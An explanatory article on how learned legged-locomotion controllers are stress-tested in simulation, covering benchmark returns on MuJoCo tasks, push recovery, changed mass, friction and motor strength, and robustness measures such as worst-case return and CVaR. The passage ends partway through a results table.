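# Stress tests for learned locomotion controllers: pushes, terrain, changed dynamics, noise and delay

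## What does a benchmark return measure, and what does a stress test change?

A locomotion controller is the rule that turns a legged robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can write this rule by hand from a model of the robot's body. In reinforcement learning, a program finds the rule, called a policy, by trial and error. It tries movements in a physics simulator, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

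Researchers usually score a policy by its return, the sum of the rewards it collects in one run. They usually measure it in the simulator where the policy learned, with the same settings. In a stress test, the tester freezes the policy, changes the simulation (for example, by shoving the robot, roughening the ground, making the torso heavier, or adding noise or delay to the sensor signals), and measures how much of the performance remains.

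### The standard tasks

Much of the evidence comes from five simulated bodies named Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. They run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch the ground. The tasks appeared in 2016 in OpenAI's Gym, a software library now maintained as *Gymnasium* (2024). According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, "hundreds if not thousands" of papers have used them, although the robot models date from about 2012 and are not realistic. The Ant, for instance, stands 75 cm tall but weighs 911 grams. Papers on new algorithms still report scores on these bodies, including *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026).

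Hopper is the simplest of the five: a single leg with three motorized joints, confined to a vertical plane. Every 8 milliseconds the policy receives 11 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles, the velocities of these five, and the torso's forward speed) and returns three torques. The simulator computes where the body is 8 milliseconds later and pays a reward:

$$r = 1 + \text{forward speed in m/s} - 0.001 \times \text{sum of squared motor commands}$$

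The 1 is the alive bonus, which the hopper earns at every step for staying upright. An episode, or one run, lasts at most 1,000 steps (8 simulated seconds). It ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which the simulator treats as a fall. Each episode starts from almost the same upright pose, with a random offset of at most 0.005 in every position and velocity.

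The other bodies follow the same scheme with different constants. The table gives the default settings from the Farama Foundation's documentation for *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*.

| Task | Body | Motor commands | Alive bonus per step | An episode ends early if | Scale of random offset at start | Full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, in a plane | 3 | 1 | torso falls to 0.7 m or tilts 0.2 rad | 0.005 | 8 s |
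| Walker2d | two legs, in a plane | 6 | 1 | torso leaves 0.8–2.0 m or tilts 1 rad | 0.005 | 8 s |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, in a plane | 6 | none | never | 0.1 | 50 s |
| Ant | four legs, in 3D | 8 | 1 | torso leaves 0.2–1.0 m | 0.1 | 50 s |
| Humanoid | two legs and two arms, in 3D | 17 | 5 | torso leaves 1.0–2.0 m | 0.01 | 15 s |

The meaning of a score depends on these constants. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists reference returns of 3,226 on Hopper and 10,574 on HalfCheetah for TD3, a widely used learning algorithm from 2018. Random motor commands score 19 on Hopper. At most 1,000 of TD3's Hopper score is alive bonus, so a hopper that stays up for the whole episode must average about 2.2 m/s to score 3,226. HalfCheetah has no alive bonus, and TD3's score there implies an average speed of at least 10.6 m/s.

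Return also combines speed and survival time, which an engineer would want to measure separately. A hopper that stands still for 8 seconds collects about 1,000 points, and so does one that runs at 3 m/s and falls after 2 seconds. A humanoid that stays on its feet without taking a step collects 5,000 points in alive bonus.

### The return as a formula

Formally, each task is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It consists of:

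- a set of states $s$ (here, positions and velocities) and a set of actions $a$ (motor commands);
- a transition rule $P$, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a reward function $r$;
- a distribution $\rho$ of starting states;
- a horizon $T$, here 1,000 steps.

A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, and its expected return is

$$J(\pi; P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_1 \sim \rho,\quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

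The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the randomness in starts, actions and transitions. Steps after a fall add nothing to the return. Learning algorithms often maximize a discounted return, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that early rewards count for more. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. Published scores are normally the undiscounted sum.

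*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library for comparing robust learning methods, uses $P_0$ for the transition rule of the nominal environment, meaning the simulator with its default masses, frictions and timings. A benchmark score estimates $J(\pi; P_0)$, the return of policy $\pi$ under that rule, from a limited number of episodes. A stress test keeps the same policy and estimates its return after a change to the transition rule or to the signals that pass between policy and body.

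### Where a disturbance can enter

The loop runs from state to observation to action to next state, and a disturbance can enter it at four places.

A stress test can change the observation, so that the policy receives an altered reading $\tilde{s}_t = s_t + \text{noise}$ of the body's true state $s_t$, as from a drifting gyroscope. It can change the action, so that the policy issues $a_t$ but the motors execute a different command $\tilde{a}_t$ because they jitter or have lost their calibration. It can change the body's own dynamics, for example with a heavier torso or a longer leg, so that the same command in the same pose produces a different movement. It can also change the surroundings, with a slippery floor, a slope, wind or a shove.

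*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds its test suite from modules of this kind, called disruptors, and groups body and surroundings together in an "environment-disruptor". The two are still worth distinguishing, because a robot carries its own mass everywhere, whereas the floor may change from one stride to the next.

Delay can affect observations or actions. With a slow sensor, the policy receives the state from $\delta$ steps ago, and a slow motor executes $a_{t-\delta}$ instead of $a_t$. On Hopper, one step of delay is 8 milliseconds. Any disturbance can stay constant for a whole episode, take a new value at every step, or occur as one sudden event, and the tester may draw it at random or choose it adversarially.

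### Disturbances in training and disturbances only at test

A result means something different if the policy was trained with the disturbance. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on the default Hopper and changes the torso mass or floor friction only afterwards, so its test measures how well a skill learned under one condition carries over to others. The experiment repeats training with five random seeds, because results differ between training runs, and averages 20 episodes for each policy.

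Other methods include the variation in training. Domain randomization draws the simulator's parameters at random, usually for each episode, so a later test within the training range requires much less generalization. If the torso weighed 3 to 5 kg during training, a test at 4 kg is interpolation, while a test at 7 kg is extrapolation. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores policies only under "held-out" perturbations of sensors, motors and physics, meaning ones absent from training. "Held-out" can refer to new random draws from the training range or to a new range, and a robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing which.

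### Measures of what is left

Let $\xi$ stand for one test condition, such as a friction value, and $\Xi$ for the uncertainty set, the whole range of conditions under test. The average-case return is the mean of $J(\pi; \xi)$ over $\Xi$. The worst-case return is the lowest of these values:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\xi \in \Xi} J(\pi; \xi).$$

Zouitine and colleagues point out that domain randomization maximizes the average return over the set, not the worst-case return. A comparison by average return therefore suits it better than one by minimum return. Testers can also try only a limited number of conditions, so the minimum they measure may miss a worse condition that lies between two of those they tried.

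Two measures sit between average and minimum. The 10th percentile is the value below which a tenth of the results lie. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of everything at or below such a percentile. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it for a random result $X$ and a fraction $\alpha$ as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right],$$

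where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$, the value at risk, is the $\alpha$-quantile of $X$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is the mean of the worst tenth. As $\alpha$ grows towards 1 it approaches the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the minimum. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) reports both the mean and the CVaR of its four-legged robot's policies in eight changed environments.

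The choice of $X$ matters as much as the choice of $\alpha$. Chan and colleagues apply CVaR to repeated episodes of one fixed policy and, separately, to the final scores of different training runs. In a stress test, $X$ can also be the mean return in each condition. Suppose that at every friction value, a policy earns 3,000 in 19 episodes out of 20 and 100 in the other. Its mean return is 2,855 in every condition, so its worst-case return is also 2,855. Its CVaR over single episodes at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 100, which is the relevant number for someone who has to repair the robot.

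Survival rate is the share of episodes without a fall. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) measures it over 20 trials of 20 seconds each, in which a simulated humanoid receives a one-second push from a random direction every 5 seconds. Survival rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure whether the robot makes progress. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a policy that never fell because it stood still, missing its target speed by 0.80 m/s. On HalfCheetah, no episode ends early, so survival needs a separate definition.

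All these measures summarize a degradation curve, which plots return against the size of the disturbance. For Hopper, Chen and colleagues multiply gravity by 0.9 and 1.1 at their mildest level and by 0.6 and 1.4 at their harshest, with two levels in between. Return can fall gradually or abruptly as the disturbance grows, and the curves of two methods can cross. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a crossing between its own method and PolyGRAD, which it builds on. PolyGRAD scored slightly higher in the default environment but lower once the physics changed.

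To compare tasks, researchers first rescale the returns, because 3,000 is a good score on Hopper and a poor one on HalfCheetah. A common choice is

$$\frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{TD3 return} - \text{random return}},$$

which gives 0 for random motor commands and 1 for TD3's reference score.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Two hoppers, A and B, learned to hop at a friction of 1.0, and a tester runs both at five friction values.

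| Friction | Mean return of A | Mean return of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 600 | 2,100 |
| 0.7 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 1.0 (default) | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 1.3 | 3,500 | 2,650 |
| 1.6 | 3,300 | 2,550 |
| Average case | 2,800 | 2,500 |
| CVaR, worst two of five | 1,800 | 2,300 |
| Worst case | 600 | 2,100 |

Controller A's return is 900 points higher than B's on the ordinary benchmark and 300 points higher on average across conditions, but B's worst-case return is 1,500 points higher than A's. A earns 3.6 points per step when all goes well, so a return of 600 corresponds to a fall after about 170 steps, or 1.3 seconds. CVaR, the average return over the worst conditions, is higher for B when it covers the worst two or three conditions and higher for A once the fourth is included.

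The ranking also depends on the range of friction the tester chooses. Without the test at 0.4, A wins on every measure in the table. With a sixth test at friction 0.3, where A earns 300 and B earns 1,900, A loses its lead in average return, with 2,383 to B's 2,400. Which hopper is better therefore depends on the floors the robot will be used on and how serious a fall would be.

### Why one training condition permits a fragile policy

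Training could have left A fragile because it maximized $J(\pi; P_0)$, and $P_0$ contains a single friction value. Suppose the fastest gait pushes off with the most force the foot can apply without slipping at that friction. Training favours that gait because it is slightly faster, and the objective doesn't penalize the slip that the same force would cause on a slicker floor. A more cautious gait would score just as well if it had the same nominal return, so training under a single condition permits the fragile gait without forcing it.

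The start and fall rules further narrow what a return measures. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) argue that policies trained under these rules become "trajectory centric", meaning they work well only in the narrow range of states visited during training, and that even small perturbations can make a walker fall. A high score doesn't require a complex policy either. Their linear policy, which multiplies the observations by fixed weights and adds a constant, scored 3,651 on Hopper, against 3,668 for a neural network.

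Policies can exploit arbitrary details of a simulator. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the left foot in versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, while version 5 gives both feet 1.9. Training in the older versions favored gaits that suited mismatched feet. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) cites earlier observations of policies that exploit simulator quirks to move in ways no real robot could, and trains on many different dynamics for that reason.

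An extreme case comes from simulators that are neural networks fitted to recordings of a walking robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* used recordings with 10,000 rows of data and no falls. Policies trained in some of the resulting simulators fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes. In physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

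## How hard a push can learned walkers take?

If a policy works only near the states it visited in training, a push should knock the walker over. In 2017, walkers whose policies had top benchmark scores did fall when pushed. Some simulated robots trained with pushes now usually stay up after a sudden velocity change of 3 m/s. Whether they stay up still depends heavily on the direction and timing of the push, and on how much stronger it is than the pushes used in training.

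### Measuring a push

Testers push a simulated robot in two ways. Some apply a force to its torso or pelvis for a fixed time, usually a fraction of a second. Others change the velocity of its base (the torso or pelvis) in a single instant. The impulse $J$, which is force multiplied by duration, connects the two. For a force $F$ that acts for a time $\Delta t$ on a body of mass $m$,

$$J = F\,\Delta t = m\,\Delta v,$$

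where $\Delta v$ is the velocity change the force would cause if nothing else acted on the body.

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated 45 kg humanoid to walk by imitating recorded human motion. The humanoid could take a forward push of 240 N for 0.2 seconds without falling. That is an impulse of 240 × 0.2 = 48 newton-seconds (N·s), equivalent to a velocity change of 48 / 45 = 1.07 m/s.

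Pushes with equal impulse can be harder or easier to survive depending on how long they last. The humanoid's policy issues 30 commands per second, so it can respond about six times before a 0.2-second push ends. An instant velocity change gives the body all the extra momentum before the policy can respond. A walker can lean into a weak force that lasts. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tests a real four-legged robot with steady sideways pulls of 25 to 40 N and sudden pushes of 85 to 100 N. For the steady pulls, force is a more useful measure than impulse, because impulse keeps growing for as long as the pull lasts.

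The size of a push also depends on whether the tester adds to the robot's velocity or replaces it. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) sets the forward and sideways velocities of a simulated robot to random values between −5 and 5 m/s. The push is the difference between the new velocity and the old one, so a robot already running forward at 2 m/s gets no push in that direction if the new value is also 2 m/s.

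Tests on real robots need a physical push. *Booster Lab* (2026) released a 10 kg ball from a height of 1.3 m at a humanoid, which stayed on its feet. The paper estimated the impulse at up to about 50 N·s, which is the ball's entire momentum at the roughly 5 m/s it reaches after descending 1.3 m.

Dividing the impulse by body weight makes robots of different sizes easier to compare. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) does this for more than 300 pushes on Bolt, a two-legged robot with a learned controller. A force of 4% of body weight for one second changes a robot's speed by 0.39 m/s, whatever its mass. Bolt generally withstood pushes from behind and the sides better than pushes from the front.

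The same push can be easy or hard to withstand depending on which leg carries the weight. In *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a humanoid whose controller plans steps from a physics model, without learning, withstood 175 N from its left but only 80 N from its right. The push from the right moved its body away from the standing foot, so it could recover only by stepping, and its narrow stance limited the step.

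*Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (Gu, 2026) maps this dependence for another planned controller, on the two-legged robot Cassie, giving the largest velocity change the robot can absorb in one step for 12 directions and four moments of the stride. Pushes to one side require a wide step, while pushes to the other require the legs to cross. A test that uses only one moment and one direction may therefore hit a strong point or a weak one. Many tests choose the moment at random, and some use a second learner to search for the worst one. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) also repeats its backward pushes every 5 seconds, which tests whether the walker recovers its gait before the next push.

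### Good walkers that could not recover

The 2017 study by Rajeswaran and colleagues is the classic evidence that a policy can earn a high return without being able to recover from pushes. They trained a linear policy and a slightly richer one, called an RBF policy, which passes the observations through fixed random sine functions before a trained linear layer. On Walker2d, the RBF policy scored 5,867 and a published neural network scored 5,594.

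With conventional training, which included no pushes, the walker learned a limit cycle, a loop of body positions and velocities that repeats with every stride. But according to the paper, it "cannot recover from any perturbations that are delivered to it".

Rajeswaran and colleagues then tested whether different training conditions would help. They applied an external force to the walker and the hopper for 0.5 seconds along the direction of travel and measured how far each body got. All runs started from the same positions and velocities. The policies came from three training setups:

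- **With termination:** a fall ends the episode, as in the standard benchmark.
- **Without termination:** the episode continues after a fall, but every episode still starts from nearly the same pose.
- **Diverse starting states:** the episode continues after a fall, and starting poses vary widely. The walker sometimes starts lying on the ground, for example.

Diverse starting states were important for the best results, and the RBF policy was more robust than the linear one. None of the three setups included pushes, so any resistance to pushes had to come from the states the policy had visited.

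The learning rule helps explain why. The study used a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ from the steps it has just simulated:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) \propto \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t.$$

Here $J(\pi_\theta)$ is the expected return, not an impulse, and $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action $a_t$ was than the policy's usual behaviour in state $s_t$. Each term comes from a state that occurred in training, so training never corrects what the policy would do in states that did not occur.

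The standard hopper's training episodes end when it tilts past 11 degrees, so a shove that tilts it by 15 degrees puts the policy in a state it was never trained on. Removing the termination rule lets the policy train in such states, but a policy that starts upright and rarely falls will seldom reach them. A walker that starts on the ground has to learn to get up, and as it does so it passes through many of the unbalanced poses that a push can cause.

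Distance travelled can overstate push resistance, because a walker that falls, gets up and carries on can still score well. The redesigned tasks also had a different reward, and some had heavier bodies or weaker motors, so the comparison between the two setups without termination is the clearest evidence that diverse starts help.

### Push tolerance without push training

A year later, *DeepMimic* showed that a policy can tolerate strong pushes even if it was never pushed in training. Peng and colleagues rewarded their humanoid for matching the poses and velocities of a recorded motion. They then tested it by pushing its pelvis for 0.2 seconds, halfway through the motion cycle, and raising the force in steps of 10 N until the humanoid fell. The table gives the largest force it tolerated for each skill, with the equivalent velocity change for a 45 kg body in brackets.

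| Skill | Forward push | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 240 N (1.07 m/s) | 300 N (1.33 m/s) |
| Run | 720 N (3.20 m/s) | 300 N (1.33 m/s) |
| Spinkick | 690 N (3.07 m/s) | 600 N (2.67 m/s) |
| Backflip | 440 N (1.96 m/s) | 100 N (0.44 m/s) |
| Cartwheel | 200 N (0.89 m/s) | 470 N (2.09 m/s) |

The running policy tolerated three times as much forward force as the walking policy, but no more sideways force. The same body can thus have very different limits depending on what it is doing. These limits are rough, since each was measured at a single moment in the motion and, for most skills, probably from a single training run.

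Peng and colleagues suspect that much of this tolerance comes from exploration noise. During training, each command is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on the value the policy outputs. The resulting small errors keep disturbing the body, so the policy is continually trained to recover from them.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by varying the noise. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the brittle policies of 2017 also drew their commands from a bell curve. *DeepMimic* differed in several other ways that could have helped. Its episodes started at random points throughout the recorded motion, and its reward favoured returning to that motion after any deviation. Its policy also chose target angles for the joints, and a spring-like controller at each joint kept pulling towards the target between commands, whereas the 2017 policies set the torques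 directly. Theories of noise and entropy in training don't address these other differences.

### Robots that practise with pushes

Many recent locomotion policies are trained with pushes. Tests of these policies are most informative when the pushes are stronger than those used in training.

Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on a simulated four-legged robot. Its joints also have spring-like controllers, which produce the torque

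$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q},$$

where $q$ is the joint angle, $\dot{q}$ its rate of change, $K_p$ the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping. Engineers usually fix the stiffness by hand. Here, four of the six policies chose it themselves while walking: one value for each joint, one for each type of joint (hip, thigh or knee), one for each leg, or a hybrid of the last two. The other two policies had a fixed stiffness of 20 or 50.

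All six controllers trained with pushes of 50 to 150 N. In each trial, the robot walked at 0.3 m/s and received one push of 50 to 300 N for 0.1 seconds (5 to 30 N·s), at a random moment and in a random direction. The table shows the percentage of trials without a fall. Each column also includes all weaker pushes.

| Stiffness | Below 150 N | Below 200 N | Below 250 N | Below 300 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
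| One value per joint | 98.7 | 96.1 | 93.5 | 90.4 |
| One value per joint type | 100.0 | 96.6 | 89.3 | 81.6 |
| One value per leg | 99.7 | 97.7 | 92.3 | 85.7 |
| Hybrid | 99.3 | 97.0 | 91.6 | 83.9 |
| Fixed at 20 | 99.1 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| Fixed at 50 | 99.8 | 97.2 | 89.9 | 81.8 |

Of the six policies, the one with a single stiffness per joint type performed best within the training range, and the one with a separate stiffness for each joint performed worst. Over the full range, the two swapped places.

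The cumulative columns understate the difference because they combine the hard pushes with many easy ones. If the test forces were evenly spread, the policy with one stiffness per joint survived about 78% of pushes between 250 and 300 N, while the policy with one stiffness per joint type survived about 51%. But the more robust policy followed speed commands less accurately than any of the others. The gaps below 150 N are small, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so the order there may partly be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap at high forces. Pushes from the side were the hardest for all the policies.

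The ranking of methods also reverses under stronger pushes on a two-legged robot. *NaviGait* (2025) compares three methods on a simulated BRUCE humanoid in 8,192 trials with random push force, direction and timing. Its own method, which was trained with pushes, makes learned corrections to a library of precomputed gaits. It did better under moderate pushes, while a policy that imitated the same gaits but controlled the joints more freely did better under extreme ones. The paper attributes the limit to its gait library, which contains no steps in which the legs cross. Cassie needed such steps when pushed to one side.

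Other tests use pushes that are mostly outside the training range. In *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition*, Xiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the four-legged Unitree A1 with velocity pushes of up to 1 m/s in each direction, then tested them in simulation with 2,000 random pushes of up to 3 m/s. If the forward and sideways parts of each push were drawn uniformly and independently, about one in nine pushes was within the training range.

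The method first trains an ideal policy in an undisturbed simulator. The final policy then receives two extra inputs: the action this ideal policy would take and a prediction of what the robot would sense next. It survived over 300 more of the 2,000 pushes than a baseline without these inputs. Both policies did well on pushes within the training range, so testing only those would have missed most of the difference.

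Identical push training can also lead to very different results. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid with four different rewards and the same push schedule. They then pushed the simulated robot in each of four directions by changing its velocity by 3 m/s, equivalent to an impulse of 99 N·s.

| Reward in training | Trials without a fall |
|---|---|
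| Task reward only | 5.5% |
| Plus direct matching of reference momentum and foot contacts | 14.1% |
| Plus resemblance to reference poses and joint movements (AMP) | 73.4% |
| Plus resemblance to reference momentum and foot contacts (ADP) | 91.4% |

In the last two methods, a second network learns to distinguish the reference data from the policy's movement, and the policy earns reward when its movement is hard to distinguish from that data. Part of the gap between the first policy and the other three may come from tuning, because Lee and colleagues used a preliminary push-recovery test to adjust the extra rewards for those three.

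Their second measure is the largest impulse at which a policy survives more than 80% of pushes. This is 115.5 N·s for ADP and 99 N·s for AMP, which are adjacent impulses in their tests. The AMP figure also conflicts with the table, where AMP survives only 73.4% of pushes at 99 N·s. The evidence is therefore stronger for the large difference between ADP and the task reward alone than for ADP's exact margin over AMP.

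Converting force to impulse can change how severe a test looks. In *RecoverFormer*, Liu (2026) pushed a simulated G1 with up to 300 N for 0.1 seconds while it stood still. The 300 N push would change the 35 kg robot's velocity by 0.86 m/s, less than a third of the 3 m/s in the *ADP* test. The policy recovered every time at 50 and 100 N, in 85% of trials at 150 N, in 79% at 200 N, and in 68% at both 250 and 300 N. These rates are not directly comparable with those for *ADP*, because a force on the torso also tips the body and Liu required a return to stable standing.

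Whether the test pushes fall within the training range also depends on the unit. Liu's policy trained with forces of 50 to 200 N, which covers four of the six test forces. But the paper describes each training push as lasting one control step, or 0.02 seconds, which gives an impulse of at most 4 N·s. The weakest test push, 50 N for 0.1 seconds, delivers 5 N·s, so every test push had a larger impulse than any push in training.

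## What happens when mass or friction differs from training?

A heavier torso or a slicker floor affects every step, unlike a push, which lasts a fraction of a second. In tests, some standard policies fall when one physical property changes by 20 or 30%, while others carry 15% more mass with no lasting loss of reward. Weaker motors cause problems most consistently.

### How a changed body or floor disturbs a gait

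A hopping or running gait depends on when the feet meet the ground. Suppose a hopper of mass $m$ lands at speed $v_{\text{land}}$ and pushes on the ground with an average vertical force $F$ for a time $\Delta t$. It leaves the ground at a speed of

$$v_{\text{take-off}} = \frac{(F - mg)\,\Delta t}{m} - v_{\text{land}},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a mass of 5 kg, a force of 100 N and a push of 0.2 seconds, a hopper that lands at 1.02 m/s also takes off at 1.02 m/s and spends 0.21 seconds in the air. If the mass rises by 20% and the force stays the same, take-off speed drops to 0.35 m/s and the hopper lands again after 0.07 seconds. On the benchmark Hopper, that would leave 9 control steps instead of 26 to swing the leg forward.

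The loss is so large because the leg has to support the extra weight before it can accelerate the body. A policy can adjust its torques in response to the body's state, so the real effect is usually milder. But it learned those responses at one body weight, and they may be too weak or too late at another.

Friction limits a foot's horizontal push to $\mu$ times the vertical force, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If the leg pushes along its own length at an angle $\theta$ from vertical, the foot slips when $\tan\theta > \mu$. A leg at 30 degrees therefore needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.58. Lower friction may do no harm until $\mu$ falls below $\tan\theta$, and then the foot slides at every push-off. Higher friction can't cause this slip, but it can catch a foot that normally brushes or slides along the floor.

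Joint damping is a braking torque that grows with the joint's speed. More damping slows the swinging leg, so the foot arrives late. Armature is the rotational inertia that a motor's spinning parts add to a joint. A higher armature makes the leg slower to start and stop.

Motor strength matters because commands have a maximum value. If a motor loses 20% of its strength, the policy must raise a command of 0.6 to 0.75 to produce the same torque. If the command is already at the maximum of 1, the policy cannot raise it to make up for the lost torque.

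Mass and motor strength are closely related. The motion of a legged robot obeys

$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + h(q,\dot{q}) = \tau + G(q)^\top F,$$

where $q$ contains the body's position and joint angles, $M$ its masses and inertias, $h$ the effects of gravity and rotation, $\tau$ the motor torques and $F$ the ground forces, which $G$ converts into their effect on the body and joints. If every mass and inertia grows by a factor $k$, so does the whole left side. Dividing by $k$ gives the equation of the original robot with torques of $\tau/k$. The ground forces also shrink by $k$, but their direction and the slip limit stay the same. A robot that is 25% heavier throughout thus moves like the original robot with motors at 80% strength. The match is only approximate if the joints have damping, springs or armature, which don't grow with the robot's mass.

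How well a policy handles changed dynamics also depends on whether it commands torques or target joint angles. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) examines a HalfCheetah policy that sets torques directly and was trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that rewards some randomness in the actions. The policy performs worse when the dynamics change. Target joint angles would still apply on the changed body, because a low-level controller could find the new torques needed to reach them. The paper adds an adaptive controller that restores the joints' original response, which lets the unchanged policy control the robot effectively again.

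### A hopper trained at one torso mass

In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) tested how well hopping policies trained with one torso mass work with others. They trained three policies in simulation, with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9 kg, for 36,000 episodes each. They used TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

No policy succeeded across the whole range of masses, from 3 to 9 kg. According to the paper, the policies were "unstable for even slightly different masses", and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. The range is modest for a stress test, extending 50% in each direction for the policy trained at 6 kg.

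A policy trained with the paper's own method on many torso masses around 6 kg succeeded at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss of return. The hopper's leg was therefore strong enough for the whole range, and the other three policies fell because of what they had learned. The experiment is weaker evidence of how typical those three policies were, because the reported spread comes from different starting conditions, not from repeated training runs.

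### Changing two properties at once

The torso test is a one-parameter sweep, in which the tester varies one property and keeps the others at their training values. A tester can also vary two properties and show the return for each combination as a color on a heat map. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this for torso mass and ground friction, which had larger effects than the other two properties they varied, joint damping and armature.

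Researchers compared hopper policies trained on varied bodies with one trained only at the middle of each parameter's range. In this task, a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. Over a grid of changed parameters, the policy trained at the middle had a median return of 1,323, but a quarter of its results were above 3,088. It therefore hopped well under some combinations and failed under more than half.

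Sweeps that vary one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur only when mass and friction change together. In an invented example, a gait leans the leg 30 degrees at push-off, which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.58. A heavier torso delays push-off until the leg leans 35 degrees, which raises the requirement to 0.70. The table shows what happens on two floors.

| Torso | Floor friction 1.0 | Floor friction 0.65 |
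|---|---|---|
| Normal, needs 0.58 | foot holds | foot holds |
| Heavier, needs 0.70 | foot holds | foot slips |

Separate sweeps over mass and friction would miss a failure that occurs only when a heavier torso is combined with a slicker floor. Two changes can also cancel out. If all masses and all motor torques rise by 25%, the robot moves almost exactly as before. Testers therefore can't predict the effect of a combination from the effect of each change alone.

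The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of properties varied. With seven values per property, a sweep of one property has 7 conditions, a map of two has 49, and a test of four has 2,401. At 20 episodes per condition, the four-property test takes 48,020 episodes. Most testers have to choose a few properties, and they could choose the ones that make their method look best. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* guards against this by varying torso mass and friction, the same properties used in an earlier study of adversarial training.

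### Small changes in recent tests

The training ranges for real robots suggest which changes count as small. For the Unitree G1 humanoid, *HuMBLE* (2026) varies body mass between 0.9 and 1.15 times normal and the static friction of the feet between 0.6 and 1.3. A stress test that changes one property by 15 to 30% is therefore close to the variation engineers already prepare for.

Policies trained with fixed dynamics can fail when those dynamics change. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested policies of this kind under changes such as 20% more torso mass, 30% less friction, 20% weaker motors and 10% stronger gravity. To pass, a robot had to stay up and move forward 3 m in at least 90% of episodes under each change. A public hopper policy trained with TD3, which normally covers 20.3 m and scores 3,532, was tested under four changes. It stayed up in all episodes under one change,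 in 62% under another, and in none under the other two.

A TD3 walker with a normal return of 4,701 fell when its motors were 20% weaker. With the same loss of strength, a SAC humanoid succeeded in only 62.5% of episodes. These results come from one trained policy per robot, so they show that high-scoring policies can be brittle, but not how common this is.

It was possible to pass the hopper test. Wei and colleagues also had language models write controllers as ordinary programs, without neural networks. In six of nine sessions, the resulting hopper controller passed under all four changes, though the best of these scored only 2,145 in the normal simulator.

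When the models instead had to match TD3's return, the successful programs for the hopper and the walker used linear rules whose coefficients the models had found by automated search. Almost every change made these fast controllers fall. Controllers can therefore be brittle without reinforcement learning, and a more likely cause is optimizing for speed under a single condition.

The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Control for Fast Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*. They trained SAC policies in unchanged simulators of three robots: the four-legged Unitree Go1, the two-legged Cassie and the Unitree H1 humanoid. In each 5,000-step test episode, the robot's physics changed at step 500 and stayed changed. The table shows the policies' average results over 30 trials without adaptation. A final reward of 1 equals normal performance,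 and the last column gives the time the policy took to regain half the reward it lost after the change.

| Robot | Change | Final reward, relative to normal | Steps to regain half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie | mass × 1.15 | 1.04 | 1,351 |
| Cassie | friction × 1.4 | 0.96 | 2,800 |
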